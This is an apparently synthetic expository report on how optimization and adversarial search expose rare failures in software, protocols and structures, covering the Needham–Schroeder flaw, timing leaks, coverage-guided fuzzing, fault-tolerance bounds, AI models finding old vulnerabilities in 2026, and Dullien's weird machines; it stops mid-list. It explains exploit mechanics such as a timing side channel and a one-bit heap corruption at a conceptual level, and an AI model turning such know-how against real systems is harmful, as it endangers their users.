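# Adversarial optimization pressure and unexpected failures in engineered systems

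## What optimization pressure means and which failures it produces

Optimization pressure is the selection of inputs, designs or actions by their effect on some result. It makes rare cases with that effect turn up far more often than they would by chance. A thief who tries car doors along a street until one opens is applying a little of this pressure to the cars' owners. Engineers worry about it because a system can run for years on normal inputs and then break the first day somebody looks for an input that breaks it. These failures differ from ordinary bugs, which are departures from intended behaviour that normal use or testing would reveal. Many of the best-documented cases come from computer security, but the idea applies to any engineered system.

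In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a philanthropist named Amber asks Coral, a security professional, why it is so much harder to keep strangers out of software than to keep it from crashing. The fictional dialogue, which Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2017, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. Amber's doubt is reasonable, because a program that crashes is already doing something its programmer didn't expect, and programmers already have to prevent that.

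### Why selection matters more than the enemy

Coral gives a calculation for a program that accepts one kilobyte of input per session. A kilobyte is about 8,000 bits, so there are 2^8,000 possible inputs, or roughly 10^2,400. If 10^100 of them make the program misbehave, only one input in 10^2,300 is bad. A computer that received a billion inputs a second, chosen without regard to the flaw, would need about 10^2,291 seconds to hit a bad one. The universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Somebody who understands the program, however, may be able to work out what a bad input looks like and send it.

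Amber takes this to mean that the programmer faces an opponent who may be more intelligent. Coral calls that almost right: "What matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part." An opponent's intelligence makes no difference if a program has no bad inputs. When bad inputs do exist, anything that steers towards them is dangerous, and intelligence matters only as a way of steering.

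The steering can therefore happen without hostility. For example, a team might try ten thousand wing shapes in a simulator and keep the one with the best score. Nobody on the team wants a bad wing, but if the simulator scores a few odd shapes too high, the team is far more likely to end up with one of those than if it had picked a shape at random.

Real users send names, dates and passwords, not the random kilobytes in Coral's picture. These cluster in a tiny region of the possible inputs, so ordinary use quickly exposes a flaw there. Coral's argument still holds for flaws outside that region, which probably make up most of the flaws left in a mature product, since users have already run into the others.

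### Murphy's computer and Satan's computer

Security engineers drew a similar contrast long before the dialogue. *Programming Satan's Computer*, a 1995 paper by the Cambridge computer scientists Anderson and Needham, discusses cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges by which computers prove who they are or agree on a secret key. Such a protocol may have only two to five messages, yet one published protocol had a disastrous flaw that went unnoticed for twelve years, and another, which Needham had designed with Michael Schroeder, had one that went unnoticed for seventeen.

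They explained that the messages travel over a network that the opponent may control. Such a network amounts to a computer that gives answers "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". They called it Satan's computer and contrasted it with Murphy's, the everyday machine on which things go wrong by accident.

In his May 2001 foreword to Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, Bruce Schneier ranked three kinds of program by how hard they are to build. An ordinary program takes persistence, because the programmer can keep trying until it works. A reliable program also has to survive random errors, which is much harder, though engineers have good methods for it. A secure program has to survive somebody who makes it fail in the worst way at the worst time, "again and again". The repetition deserves as much attention as the malice. A failure that needs three rare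 coincidences will hardly ever happen by accident, but an attacker who has learned what they are can produce them repeatedly.

Engineers outside security also think about failure. Schneier came close to denying this in his 2008 essay *The Security Mindset*, where he wrote that good engineering is about making things work and security is about how things can be made to fail. Several readers objected that good engineers think about failure constantly. Another reader drew what seems the better distinction, that engineers mostly study failures no intelligent agent arranges, such as floods and lightning strikes.

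An attacker does not always need a long search. Anderson and Needham cite surveys of banks and utility meters in which the great majority of real security failures came from people exploiting blunders. One maker of prepaid electricity meters protected the amount of credit on each token but forgot to protect the tariff. People could make tokens priced at a fraction of a cent per kilowatt-hour, which kept a meter running almost forever.

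### Specifications, threat models and worst cases

A *specification* is a written or assumed statement of what a system should do and on which inputs. For example, a cash machine's specification includes "Pay out cash when the customer enters the right PIN." An *adversary* is a person or program that chooses inputs to make the system fail, so a customer who mistypes a PIN is not an adversary.

One of Britain's largest banks wanted its cash machines to pay out small sums while its mainframes were busy overnight, so it wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip. The machine decrypted the PIN and compared it with what the customer typed. A thief with a card encoder changed the account number on his own card to somebody else's, typed his own PIN, and took the other person's money without having to break the encryption. The machines checked exactly what the bank had specified,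 but the check failed its purpose because nothing tied the PIN to the account. The thief taught the trick to others, and the bank moved to fully online processing after at least two criminal trials and some bad publicity.

A *threat model* lists what designers assume an adversary knows and can do. The flaw that went unnoticed in the Needham–Schroeder protocol for seventeen years counts as a flaw only under some threat models. In that protocol, Alice sends Bob her name and a fresh random number, encrypted so that only Bob can read them. Bob replies with her number and one of his own, encrypted for Alice, and Alice returns Bob's number, encrypted for Bob. Only the intended recipient could have read each number, so each side seems to have proof that the other is present.

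Gavin Lowe found an attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key protocol. Alice starts an exchange with Charlie, a registered but dishonest user. Charlie re-encrypts her opening message for Bob, who sees Alice's name on it and replies with a number encrypted so that only Alice can read it. Charlie forwards the reply to Alice, who decrypts it and sends the number back to him, as the protocol requires. Charlie can then use the number to convince Bob that he is Alice. Naming the parties explicitly in the messages prevents the attack.

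Needham and Schroeder had assumed an intruder who could alter, copy, replay and forge messages on the network but had no identity on the system. Paulson (2022) points out in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I* that Lowe's attack is impossible under that assumption. It becomes possible under the Dolev–Yao model, introduced five years after the protocol, which allows the intruder to be a legitimate participant. Needham could therefore maintain that his protocol did what it set out to do, even though he and Anderson had listed the attack among the serious errors of the field. Both positions make sense because the protocol met its specification against the intruder its designers assumed, but people later used it where legitimate participants could also be attackers.

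L(x) is the damage a system does on input x. The *average case* is the expected value of L(x) when x comes from the mix of inputs met in ordinary use. The *worst case* is the largest value of L(x) over all the inputs that the threat model allows. Coral's program has a one in 10^2,300 chance of failing on a random input, but in the worst case it is certain to fail. Optimization pressure moves a system from its average case towards its worst case. A bored teenager moves it some of the way, and a government agency with a year to work on it will usually move it further.

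### Two questions and four kinds of failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), a standard set of definitions, distinguishes a system's purpose from its specification. A service can fail because the system departs from the specification or because the specification doesn't adequately describe the purpose. The paper also classifies the underlying faults from eight viewpoints, which combine into 31 likely classes. Two questions matter most for this report, whether or not anyone intended harm: would ordinary use have exposed the failure, and would perfect conformity to the specification have prevented it?

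| | Perfect conformity would have prevented it | Perfect conformity would not have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary use would bring it out** | A login form that crashes on names with apostrophes | London's Millennium Bridge, which swayed under a crowd in 2000 |
| **Ordinary use would not bring it out** | A login form that fails only on one rare crafted input | A correct login form whose response time gives the password away |

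Mishandling apostrophes in names is a common, ordinary bug. According to The Seattle Times' *Punctuation in names foils some computers* (2008), computer systems mishandled O'Brien, Arab names with hyphens and Dutch names with a space after "van". A software director whom the paper interviewed blamed sloppy programming. Anyone who tests such a form with names from a Dublin telephone directory will find the bug quickly. Some cases are harder to classify, because the form didn't crash. A filter rejected the name because the programmer had written a rule for names without thinking of O'Brien. If that rule counts as the specification, the form followed it correctly and the rule was wrong.

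A recent flaw in the telnet server of GNU InetUtils, a free software package, shows how a rare crafted input can cause a failure. Telnet is an old method of logging in to a computer over a network. The server takes a user name from the person connecting and passes it to a separate login program, which has an option to skip the password check. In January 2026, *GNU InetUtils Security Advisory* (Josefsson, 2026) explained that the server did not check the user name before passing it on, so a visitor could send a "name" written to look like that option and gain full control of the machine without a password.

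A programmer introduced the flaw on 19 March 2015, and a researcher reported it on 19 January 2026, though someone may have found it earlier and kept quiet. The Hacker News (2026) gave its severity rating as 9.8 out of 10. Real user names don't look like command options, so ordinary logins could have continued for another decade without triggering the flaw. It clearly violated the specification, since a login service should not admit people who haven't proved who they are.

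The form that leaks the password through its response time gives the right answer every time. It compares a guess with the stored password one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch. A guess with more correct leading characters therefore takes slightly longer to reject, and a patient attacker can work out the password from the delays. The specification covered which guesses to accept but not how long the answer should take. The British cash machines belong in the same cell, because their software did what the bank asked and no honest customer would have re-encoded a card.

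### The Millennium Bridge

The remaining cell has no adversary. London's Millennium Bridge, a slender suspension footbridge over the Thames, opened on 10 June 2000. Up to 100,000 people crossed it that day, with as many as 2,000 on it at a time. When large groups walked across, the deck swung sideways until people had to hold on to the balustrades. The bridge closed on 12 June. *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, an article in Ingenia by two engineers from Arup, the firm that designed the bridge, reports that it behaved as predicted vertically and that its sideways natural frequencies were similar to those of other footbridges. The swaying came from an effect that the design calculations did not include.

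Arup's tests on the bridge found that each walker pushes sideways with an average force F = K × V, where V is the sideways speed of the deck and K is a constant. The push goes in the direction in which the deck is already moving, so every walker feeds a little energy into the sway. The structure meanwhile loses energy through its own damping. Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*, write the balance as

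c_T = c_0 + Nσ

where c_0 is the bridge's own damping, N is the number of walkers, and σ is the average contribution of one walker, which is negative over a wide range of conditions. Total damping reaches zero at N = −c_0/σ. Below that number the bridge hardly moves. Above it, any small sway grows.

Belykh and colleagues argue, from observations on almost 30 bridges and from simulations, that people walking without a common rhythm can start the sway by themselves, and that they fall into step only afterwards, if at all. The most definitive study they cite found only 20% of a crowd walking in time with the bridge. Their case looks strong, though the popular account is that the crowd fell into step and shook the bridge, and Arup's engineers also gave a central role to walking in time with the deck. On either account, the designers lacked a figure for how hard walkers push on a moving deck.

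Other bridges had swayed under crowds before, and somebody filmed the Auckland Harbour Bridge doing so during a demonstration in 1975. But few practising engineers had heard of such cases, and no published work gave a force that designers could use in their calculations. A contractor could have built the Millennium Bridge exactly to the drawings, and it would still have swayed. Years without swaying also proved little because, as the engineers noted in Ingenia, good performance under smaller crowds is no guide to what happens once the crowd reaches the critical number.

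### Where the two groups overlap

The bottom row of the table holds failures that appear only under selection, and the right-hand column holds those that nobody could find by checking a system against its intended behaviour. The timing leak is in both groups. The telnet flaw belongs only in the bottom row, because somebody had to look for a very odd input to find it, but a careful comparison of the code with its one-line purpose could have caught it in 2015. The bridge's flaw belongs only in the right-hand column, because checking the structure against the design would have revealed nothing, and it appeared without any search on the first busy day. Neither group contains the other, so the fact that an attacker found a flaw doesn't show that the specification failed to cover it.

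The bridge also differs from both bottom cells in that its engineers could design the repair for a worst case. Opening day had peaked at about 1.3 to 1.5 people per square metre, and above about 1.8 people find it so hard to walk that they push less. Arup designed for 2 per square metre, planned 37 viscous dampers to absorb the sideways motion, and could be fairly confident that it had covered the worst that pedestrians would do. Pedestrians don't look for a direction of movement that the engineers left undamped, whereas an attacker who finds one way into a login service closed will usually try another.

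## How search finds failures that ordinary use and testing miss

An attacker who tries another approach when one fails is searching, and search methods differ greatly in which failures they can find. The weakest method, feeding a program random inputs, has practically no chance of exposing a flaw as rare as the one in Coral's example.

Random testing can miss a flaw that depends on only a few characters of input. Suppose a program misbehaves only when certain bits of its input have certain values. Each extra bit doubles the average number of random tries needed to trigger the failure. At a billion tries a second, this takes about a second for 30 bits, 37 years for 60 bits, and 39 billion years for 90 bits, which is nearly three times the age of the universe. Ninety bits is just over eleven characters of text, so random testing will almost never reveal that a program treats one particular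 twelve-character word differently, but anyone who reads the source code can see the word there.

### A defender with ten thousand times the hours

Random testing can find many flaws, but even a rich defender who does a great deal of it may miss others. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) gives the hypothetical example of a product the size of Windows 2000 with a million bugs, each with a mean time to failure of a billion hours. A tester would need a billion hours, on average, to run into any particular one.

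Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants a list of informers from a British Army computer. He has a day job, so he can test the system for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian's job is to stop him. Brian has the source code, dozens of PhDs and help from allied governments, which together give him 10 million hours of testing a year.

Paddy doesn't care which bug he finds. With a million bugs in the system, he can expect to find one about every 1,000 hours, or one in his first year. Brian tests for 10^7 hours in the same year and can expect to find 10^7 × 10^6 / 10^9 = 10,000 bugs. But the chance that he has found Paddy's bug is 1 − e^(−10^7/10^9), or about 1%. Anderson's paper gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, which would take 100 million hours of testing. The corrected figures strengthen his argument because they make Brian less likely to have found Paddy's bug.

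Brian does 10,000 times as much work as Paddy but will almost certainly miss the bug Paddy finds, because Paddy can use any of a million bugs and Brian has to find that same one. To have an even chance of finding it, Brian would need about 690 million hours, or 69 years at his present rate. After ten years, he has about a 10% chance of having found any given bug, and Paddy will have found around ten.

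Perhaps only 1% of the bugs affect security. Paddy then needs about a hundred people to find one useful bug a year, and Brian's chance of knowing that bug is still 1%. Brian gains more from a change that removes bugs he hasn't found, such as a new compiler that stops a whole class of them.

The calculation assumes that all bugs are equally hard to find and that Paddy and Brian find them independently, but neither assumption is quite right.

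### Why reliability grows so slowly

Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, analyzed how testing removes bugs that vary in how hard they are to find. If a bug makes a share E_i of random tests fail, the chance that it survives t tests is e^(−E_i t). This chance falls exponentially with testing, but the failure rate of a whole program can fall much more slowly. When an engineer named Adams reviewed the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems in the 1980s, he found that the failure rate fell only as k/t, where k is a constant, so ten times as much testing made failures only ten times rarer.

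Ordinary testing removes common bugs quickly but leaves many rare ones. Imagine a program with one bug that appears about once in 10 hours of use, another that appears once in 100 hours, another once in 1,000, and so on. After 1,000 hours of testing and repair, the 10-hour and 100-hour bugs are almost certainly gone, but the 1,000-hour bug has a 37% chance of still being there, and most of the rarer ones remain. Together, the remaining bugs cause a failure about every 2,100 hours. After 10,000 hours of testing and repair, failures come about every 21,000 hours.

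Part of the result needs very few assumptions. If testers fix every bug they find and add no new ones, the failure rate can only fall. Up to time t, the rate has therefore always been at least its present value E(t), so the testers should have found at least t × E(t) bugs. They can't have found more than the N_0 bugs the program started with, so E(t) is at most N_0/t.

Brady and colleagues also argue that in large systems the failure rate stays close to k/t over a wide range of testing times. This claim depends on there being many bugs with very different failure rates, which Adams's data support. Anderson's million identical bugs would not follow this pattern, since a year of Brian's work would lower their combined failure rate by only 1%.

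The formula also applies only to the kind of inputs that the testers use. A debugging team can learn almost nothing from its results about how the program will behave for a customer who uses it differently. In their own work, Brady and colleagues had seen teams reach the point where they found few new bugs, and then another tester take over and quickly find several important ones. Debugging removes the smallest number of bugs that will let the program pass its tests. An attacker also tries inputs that earlier testers didn't, but does so deliberately.

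### Whether secrecy helps

Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* argues that, under ideal conditions, hiding source code to slow attackers makes no difference in the long run. Suppose secrecy makes every bug λ times harder to find. Secrecy also slows the outside testers who find bugs for the vendor, so their t hours of work achieve only what t/λ hours would have achieved on open code. The product therefore has a failure rate of λK/t, where K is a constant that depends on the original quality of the code. The attacker, who is also λ times slower, meets failures at a rate of K/t, the same rate as if the code were open. Openness therefore helps attackers and defenders equally.

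Anderson says the theorem assumes that there are enough bugs for statistics to work, that the bugs are independent and have the same distribution, that people find them at random, and that the vendor fixes each one immediately. He offers the theorem as a guide to what matters in a real case, where some of these assumptions will fail.

Vendors often wait to fix bugs that customers report. According to Adams, IBM fixed a mainframe bug the eighth time customers reported it. When Anderson was writing, most network attacks used flaws for which a patch already existed.

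Bugs can also be related to one another. Banks had used special processors to protect cash machine PINs for about 20 years without a known attack, mostly because few people outside the payment industry had tried to find one. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the processors lost most of their protective value.

The number of people trying to break a system can also change suddenly. In the early 1990s, Sky TV encrypted the channel that showed *Star Trek*. Students in Germany could no longer watch it legally, so they put considerable effort into breaking the encryption.

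### What feedback adds

A searcher who learns a little from each failed attempt can do much better than one who has to start again each time. Passwords are a simple example. An ordinary English keyboard has 95 printable symbols, so an eight-character password has 95^8, or about 6.6 × 10^15, possible values. If a server reports only whether a guess is correct and accepts a thousand guesses a second, trying them all takes about 210,000 years.

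The login form with the timing leak, from the previous section, lets an attacker work out the password one character at a time. He tries up to 95 symbols in the first position, keeps the one that takes slightly longer to reject, and moves on to the second position. Eight positions take at most 8 × 95 = 760 guesses, or less than a second at the same rate. If the timings are so noisy that he has to repeat every guess a thousand times, the attack takes about 13 minutes.

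Each extra character multiplies the work of the blind search by 95 but adds only 95 guesses to the guided one. The guided search would find a twenty-character password in at most 1,900 guesses. It works only because the form reveals each correct character separately. If a guess with seven correct characters took no longer to reject than one with none, the attacker would have to try up to 6.6 × 10^15 possibilities. Trained classifiers often reveal much more than this form does, because an attacker can calculate how to change every part of the input at once.

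Programmers use the same principle to test software. *Fuzzing* means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. A fuzzer that generates inputs blindly can't get past a 90-bit trigger. A coverage-guided fuzzer records which parts of the code each input reaches. When an input reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it and makes further changes to it. AFL++'s *Technical Details*, the documentation of a widely used fuzzer, adds that these inputs join the earlier ones without automatically replacing them, so the fuzzer can explore mutually exclusive features of a file format.

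Michał Zalewski, who wrote the original AFL, demonstrated this in *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014). He used AFL to test a program that reads JPEG images, starting from a text file containing the word "hello". The program rejected the file because a JPEG has to start with two particular bytes. Within a millisecond or so, AFL had changed the first byte to the correct value. The program still rejected the file, but it ran slightly different code before doing so, so AFL kept the changed file. It then made further changes to that file and soon found the second byte.

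A blind search for two bytes has 65,536 combinations to try, while finding the bytes one at a time takes at most 512 tries. The same saving applied to the later parts of the file, such as the tables that a JPEG needs for decompression. AFL started with no information about the JPEG format. After about six hours on an eight-core computer and several hundred million runs, it produced a valid image, which was blank, grey, 3 pixels wide and 784 pixels tall.

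AFL depends on partly correct inputs running different code from wholly incorrect ones. Zalewski's example of a check that would defeat it compares a fourteen-character phrase in a single step. An input with thirteen correct characters runs the same code as one with none, so AFL would have to search about 5 × 10^33 combinations without guidance. For similar reasons, he didn't expect AFL to produce PNG images or complicated web pages from the starting input "hello".

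### The same number of faults, random or chosen

Engineers in two fields can measure exactly how the effects of random faults differ from those of deliberately chosen ones, because they can fix the number of faults and change only how the faults arise. One field is coding theory, which studies how to send messages over a channel that corrupts some of the bits. Suppose a sender transmits a 1,000-bit message by repeating each bit several times, and the receiver takes the majority value of each group. The channel flips 10% of the transmitted bits.

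| Copies of each bit | Bits flipped | Message bits wrong if the flips are random | Message bits wrong if an opponent chooses the flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | about 9 | 166 |
| 9 | 900 | about 1 | 180 |
| 15 | 1,500 | about 0.03 | 187 |

When each message bit is sent as a group of five copies, random flips spoil the bit only if at least three happen to land in its group. An opponent puts exactly three flips in each group he attacks, so he wastes almost none. Adding copies nearly eliminates random errors but makes the opponent slightly more effective, because the number of flips he is allowed grows with the length of the transmission.

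Better codes far outperform repetition, but a gap remains. Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that if a channel flips each bit independently with probability p, a sender can transmit up to 1 − H(p) message bits per transmitted bit with an arbitrarily small chance of error, if the blocks are long enough. Here H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The limit is about 0.19 when p is one quarter, and it stays above zero for any p below one half.

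If an opponent can see the whole transmission and flip any quarter of the bits, the achievable rate falls to zero. This follows from a bound that Morris Plotkin published in 1960. In any large set of codewords of length n, some pair differ in at most about n/2 places. The opponent flips half of the bits in which they differ, and the receiver gets a string equally close to both. This limit holds if the receiver must name one message, must be right for every message, and shares no secret with the sender. Below a quarter, some codes survive any choice of flips, but at a lower rate than Shannon's. A receiver who may give a short list of possible messages can tolerate more flips.

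Groups of computers that keep copies of the same data have a similar problem. Suppose that up to f of n computers may fail and that messages may be delayed, so nobody can tell a slow computer from a stopped one. The group can't wait for more than n − f replies, because the other f may never come. Any two sets of n − f computers share at least n − 2f members. If faulty computers only stop, one shared member is enough to carry a decision from one set to the other, so n must be at least 2f + 1. If faulty computers can send false messages, the shared members must include a working one even when f of them are faulty, so n − 2f must be at least f + 1, and n at least 3f + 1.

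Surviving f crashed machines takes 2f + 1 machines in total, and surviving f machines that send false messages takes 3f + 1, so ten failures require 21 or 31 machines. Cynthia Dwork, Nancy Lynch and Larry Stockmeyer proved in 1988 that both numbers are necessary, even with signed messages, if message delays eventually become bounded but nobody knows when. If every message arrives within a known time, f + 1 machines are enough for crashes, and agreement despite false messages requires 3f + 1 machines only when messages are unsigned.

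Ten extra machines are a modest addition that protects the system against machines that send false messages, but only if no more than ten of the machines are faulty. If all 31 run the same program, one input that breaks the program can make all 31 fail. This wouldn't contradict the theorem, which doesn't cover more than ten faulty machines.

### What AI models found in 2026

In 2026 researchers began using AI language models on a large scale to find flaws in widely used software. A model can read source code, guess where it might fail, and run the program to check, so it combines the advantages of reading and of feedback. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave the model Claude Mythos Preview a project's source code and a short request to find a vulnerability. The model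 ranked the files by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs, and then separate copies of it worked on different files. The tool AddressSanitizer detected invalid uses of memory.

The oldest bug described was 27 years old and was in OpenBSD, an operating system with a strong reputation for security. When two computers exchange data over the internet, they number the bytes, and the receiver can report which ranges have arrived. OpenBSD kept a list of the gaps. It checked the end of each reported range but not the start. Other code would crash the machine if a single report removed the only gap and added a new one. That seemed impossible, because the start of the range would have to be both below one number and above a larger one.

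OpenBSD compared these 32-bit numbers by subtracting them and checking the sign of the result. This works when the numbers are less than 2^31 apart, as they always are in legitimate connections. An attacker could send a start value about 2^31 away, which made both subtractions overflow and satisfied both conditions at once. A thousand runs of the model on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this bug cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be.

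Another bug had survived for 16 years in FFmpeg, a video library fuzzed so heavily that there are research papers on how to fuzz it. FFmpeg divides each frame into slices and labels every block with the number of its slice, reserving the label 65,535 for blocks that belong to no slice. Real video has a handful of slices per frame, but in a frame with 65,536, the last slice gets the reserved label. This makes the decoder treat an empty position as a real neighbour and write outside its memory.

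Automated tests had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without exposing the bug, according to an Anthropic figure reported by PiunikaWeb (2026). Coverage feedback probably couldn't have helped much, because FFmpeg runs much the same code on slice 60,000 as on slice 200. A fuzzer guided by coverage wouldn't keep an input just because it had more slices. Carlini and colleagues didn't consider the bug critical and thought it would be hard to turn into a working attack.

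Other teams also found old flaws. Microsoft's researchers reported 59 bugs in parts of the Linux kernel, according to ITPro's *AI discovers another decade-old security flaw*. The bugs were over eight years old on average, and three were over 20. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes a flaw that lasted 21 years because it appeared only when two settings were used together. One setting required clients to prove their identity with certificates, and the other should only have delayed that check but turned it off.

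A bug's age is weak evidence that it was hard to find, since a simple bug can last for decades in a file that nobody reads. The FFmpeg bug is better evidence than most because so many people had tested that code.

### How many of the findings were real

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 22 May, covers 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical in severity. Six outside security firms assessed most of them, and Anthropic assessed a few itself. They judged 90.6% to be real vulnerabilities and confirmed 62.4% as high or critical. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that it found while testing the model.

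Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, describes a less impressive result in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). Curl has over twenty billion installations. Its developers had fuzzed the code for years, and other AI tools had recently led to 200 to 300 fixes. The Mythos report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, Stenberg's team accepted one, of low severity. Three others described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and the last was an ordinary bug.

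Stenberg concluded that Mythos was at most slightly better than the earlier AI tools, though he considers all of them much better than traditional code analysers. He also pointed out that the earlier tools had easier bugs to find, as one would expect from the k/t formula. The tools had all reported more vulnerabilities of familiar kinds and none of a new kind.

The difference between these results may come partly from feedback. AddressSanitizer gives a clear signal when a bug misuses memory. Carlini and colleagues say that Mozilla confirmed all 112 of the Firefox bugs they had reported using an earlier model. The curl report included no memory errors, so the model had to judge whether the code did what its developers intended, which no tool could settle. Five findings in one project are too few to be sure of this explanation.

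Later figures are also mixed. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), written for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, examined Anthropic's public list of reported flaws. Nearly five months after the project began, the list had 2,736 entries, of which maintainers had fixed 202 and Anthropic had withdrawn 245. Garrity saw this as reason to doubt that over 91% of the findings were real. The withdrawals are only 9% of the list, so they don't contradict that figure yet, but 2,096 reported findings still had no confirmed fix, and some of those may turn out to be mistakes.

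In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) objected that Anthropic had released too few details for outsiders to check its data. His evidence on severity is stronger. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

### When searchers find the same bug

Different people often find the same bug independently, although in Anderson's model two people who each find one bug out of a million have only a one-in-a-million chance of finding the same one. Several teams independently found the ten-year-old flaw in the NGINX web server that ITPro reported. Garrity counted 18 flaws on Anthropic's list that somebody had fixed before Anthropic reported them.

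A similar case involving PHP, the language behind a large share of websites, is weaker evidence. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) reports that a researcher at the security firm Calif and researchers at OpenAI found a way to exploit the same flaw on the same day in August. But they were working in the same programme with the same company's tools, and PHP's maintainers had known about the underlying problem since 2024. Its age is also uncertain, since IT Brew's *PHP vulnerability shows need for open-source maintenance* dates it to 2014 and ITPro says it lasted almost 15 years.

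The repeated discoveries suggest that people with similar tools tend to find similar bugs. So if Brian searches with the tool that Paddy is going to use, his chance of having found Paddy's bug should be well above 1%. He still has to fix it before Paddy looks. In May, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity bugs to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them.

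## Computation in states the programmer never designed

The OpenBSD bug in the previous section let an attacker crash a computer, while the telnet bug gave him full control of one. How much an attacker gains from a bug depends largely on what the program does after its first wrong step. People who write attacks for a living have understood this for decades but have seldom written it down. Thomas Dullien turned their knowledge into definitions in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017), and used them to prove that one version of a small program resists an attacker who can easily defeat another version.

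### The intended machine and the real computer

A programmer usually wants a machine that does a particular job. A ticket machine, for example, should wait for coins, keep a running total, and print a ticket when the total reaches the price. It has a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them when input arrives. This *intended machine* has no bugs by definition, because it does exactly what the programmer wants.

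The programmer has only a general-purpose computer, so he writes a program that makes it imitate the intended machine. The computer has far more states than the imitation needs. Dullien's toy computer has only 65,536 memory cells of 32 bits each, but its memory can hold any of 2^2,097,152 different patterns.

Dullien sorts these states into three groups. A *sane* state represents a state of the intended machine, such as "40 pence paid so far." A *transitory* state occurs partway through a normal step, such as when the program has read a coin's value but hasn't yet added it to the total. It always leads to the right sane state, whatever input comes next. Every other state is a *weird state*, such as a total of minus three pence. A programming mistake, a damaged file or a hardware fault can put the computer into a weird state. One such hardware fault is Rowhammer, in which heavy use of one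 part of memory flips bits in another.

The program usually cannot detect that it is in a weird state, so it keeps applying the operations that the programmer wrote for sane states. These usually turn one weird state into another. The input still determines which operation runs next, so anyone who controls the input can choose a sequence of operations on states that nobody designed. This amounts to programming a new computer, called the *weird machine*, whose instructions are the program's normal operations and whose programs are sequences of inputs.

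A security property is a statement that always holds for the intended machine and that an attacker wants to make false, such as "Nobody gets a ticket without paying." An *exploit* is a program for the weird machine that breaks a security property. To run an exploit, the attacker puts the computer into a suitable sane state, triggers the move into a weird state, and then sends the inputs that make up the exploit.

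Weird machines are awkward to program because the attacker has to work out from the host program what each instruction does. Dullien (2016) points out in *Understanding the fundamentals of attacks* that attackers can reuse much of this work. Different versions of the same software produce similar weird machines, so attackers specialise in one target and build up libraries of pieces that work on it.

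### A store for passwords and secrets

Dullien's main example is a store that holds up to 5,000 pairs of a password and a secret, both nonzero 32-bit numbers. A user sends the store two numbers, p and s. The store prints 0 if either number is zero, or if p is new and the store is full. Otherwise, it saves the pair if p is new. If it already holds a pair with password p, it prints that pair's secret and deletes the pair without saving s.

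Nobody should be able to get a secret out without knowing or guessing its password. To make this precise, Dullien defines a game. The attacker first chooses a strategy, which may involve chance. The defender picks p and s at random. The attacker exchanges some messages with the store, the defender saves his pair, and the attacker exchanges some more. If the attacker sends n messages in all, the security property is

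P(the store prints the defender's secret) ≤ n / 2^32

An attacker who sends a million messages should therefore succeed at most about once in 4,295 games.

Dullien then lets the attacker stop the program once during the game, at any point, flip one bit of memory, and resume it. The attacker can choose any bit outside the first seven cells, which stand for the processor's registers. Few real attackers have such precise control, so a program that withstands this attacker will also withstand many weaker ones.

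### Why one flipped bit defeats the linked list

*Linked lists* are an efficient way to write the store. Each entry takes up three neighbouring memory cells, for the password, the secret and a link, which is the address of the next entry. One list joins the entries in use and another joins the free ones, so the program doesn't have to search all 5,000 places.

The attacker saves and deletes a few pairs of his own until one of his entries sits just before the defender's in memory and another of his entries links to it. These are all normal operations, and they leave the store in a sane state. He then flips the last bit of that link, changing it from 6 (110 in binary) to 7 (111), so the program starts reading the entry one cell too late.

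| Cell | What it holds | How the program should read it | How it reads it after the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Attacker's password | Password | Skipped |
| 7 | Attacker's secret | Secret | Password |
| 8 | A link | Link | Secret |
| 9 | Defender's password | Password | Link |

The attacker sends the number in cell 7, which he knows because he chose it. The program accepts it as a password, prints the number in cell 8, and deletes what it treats as an entry. To delete an entry, the program adds it to the free list by writing the address of the next free entry, 12, into the link cell. This cell holds the defender's password, so the password becomes 12. The attacker then sends 12 as a password and receives the defender's secret.

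The attacker has sent nine messages. Guessing would have given him at most a one in 477 million chance of success, but this method works every time. Apart from the flip, he used only the store's normal operations, and the program carried out its instructions in an order the programmer had allowed. A defence that checked for diverted control flow (jumps to places where the program should never go) would have detected nothing.

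### Why the flat array holds

The slower version of the store keeps 5,000 slots in a row, each with a cell for a password and a cell for a secret, and searches them from the beginning whenever a message arrives. A flipped bit can change a stored number, but because the slots have no links, the program never uses one stored number to find another.

Dullien's proof compares the attacker with a second one who can't flip bits. If the second attacker can get the same secrets with a few more messages, the flip can't be worth more than those messages. The proof goes through the possible effects of one flip:

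- The flip may change one bit of a stored password. An attacker who knows the password can do the same without a flip by fetching the secret and saving it again under the changed password. If he doesn't know the password, he doesn't know the changed one either.
- It may change one bit of a stored secret. An attacker who knows the password can again fetch the secret and save the changed version.
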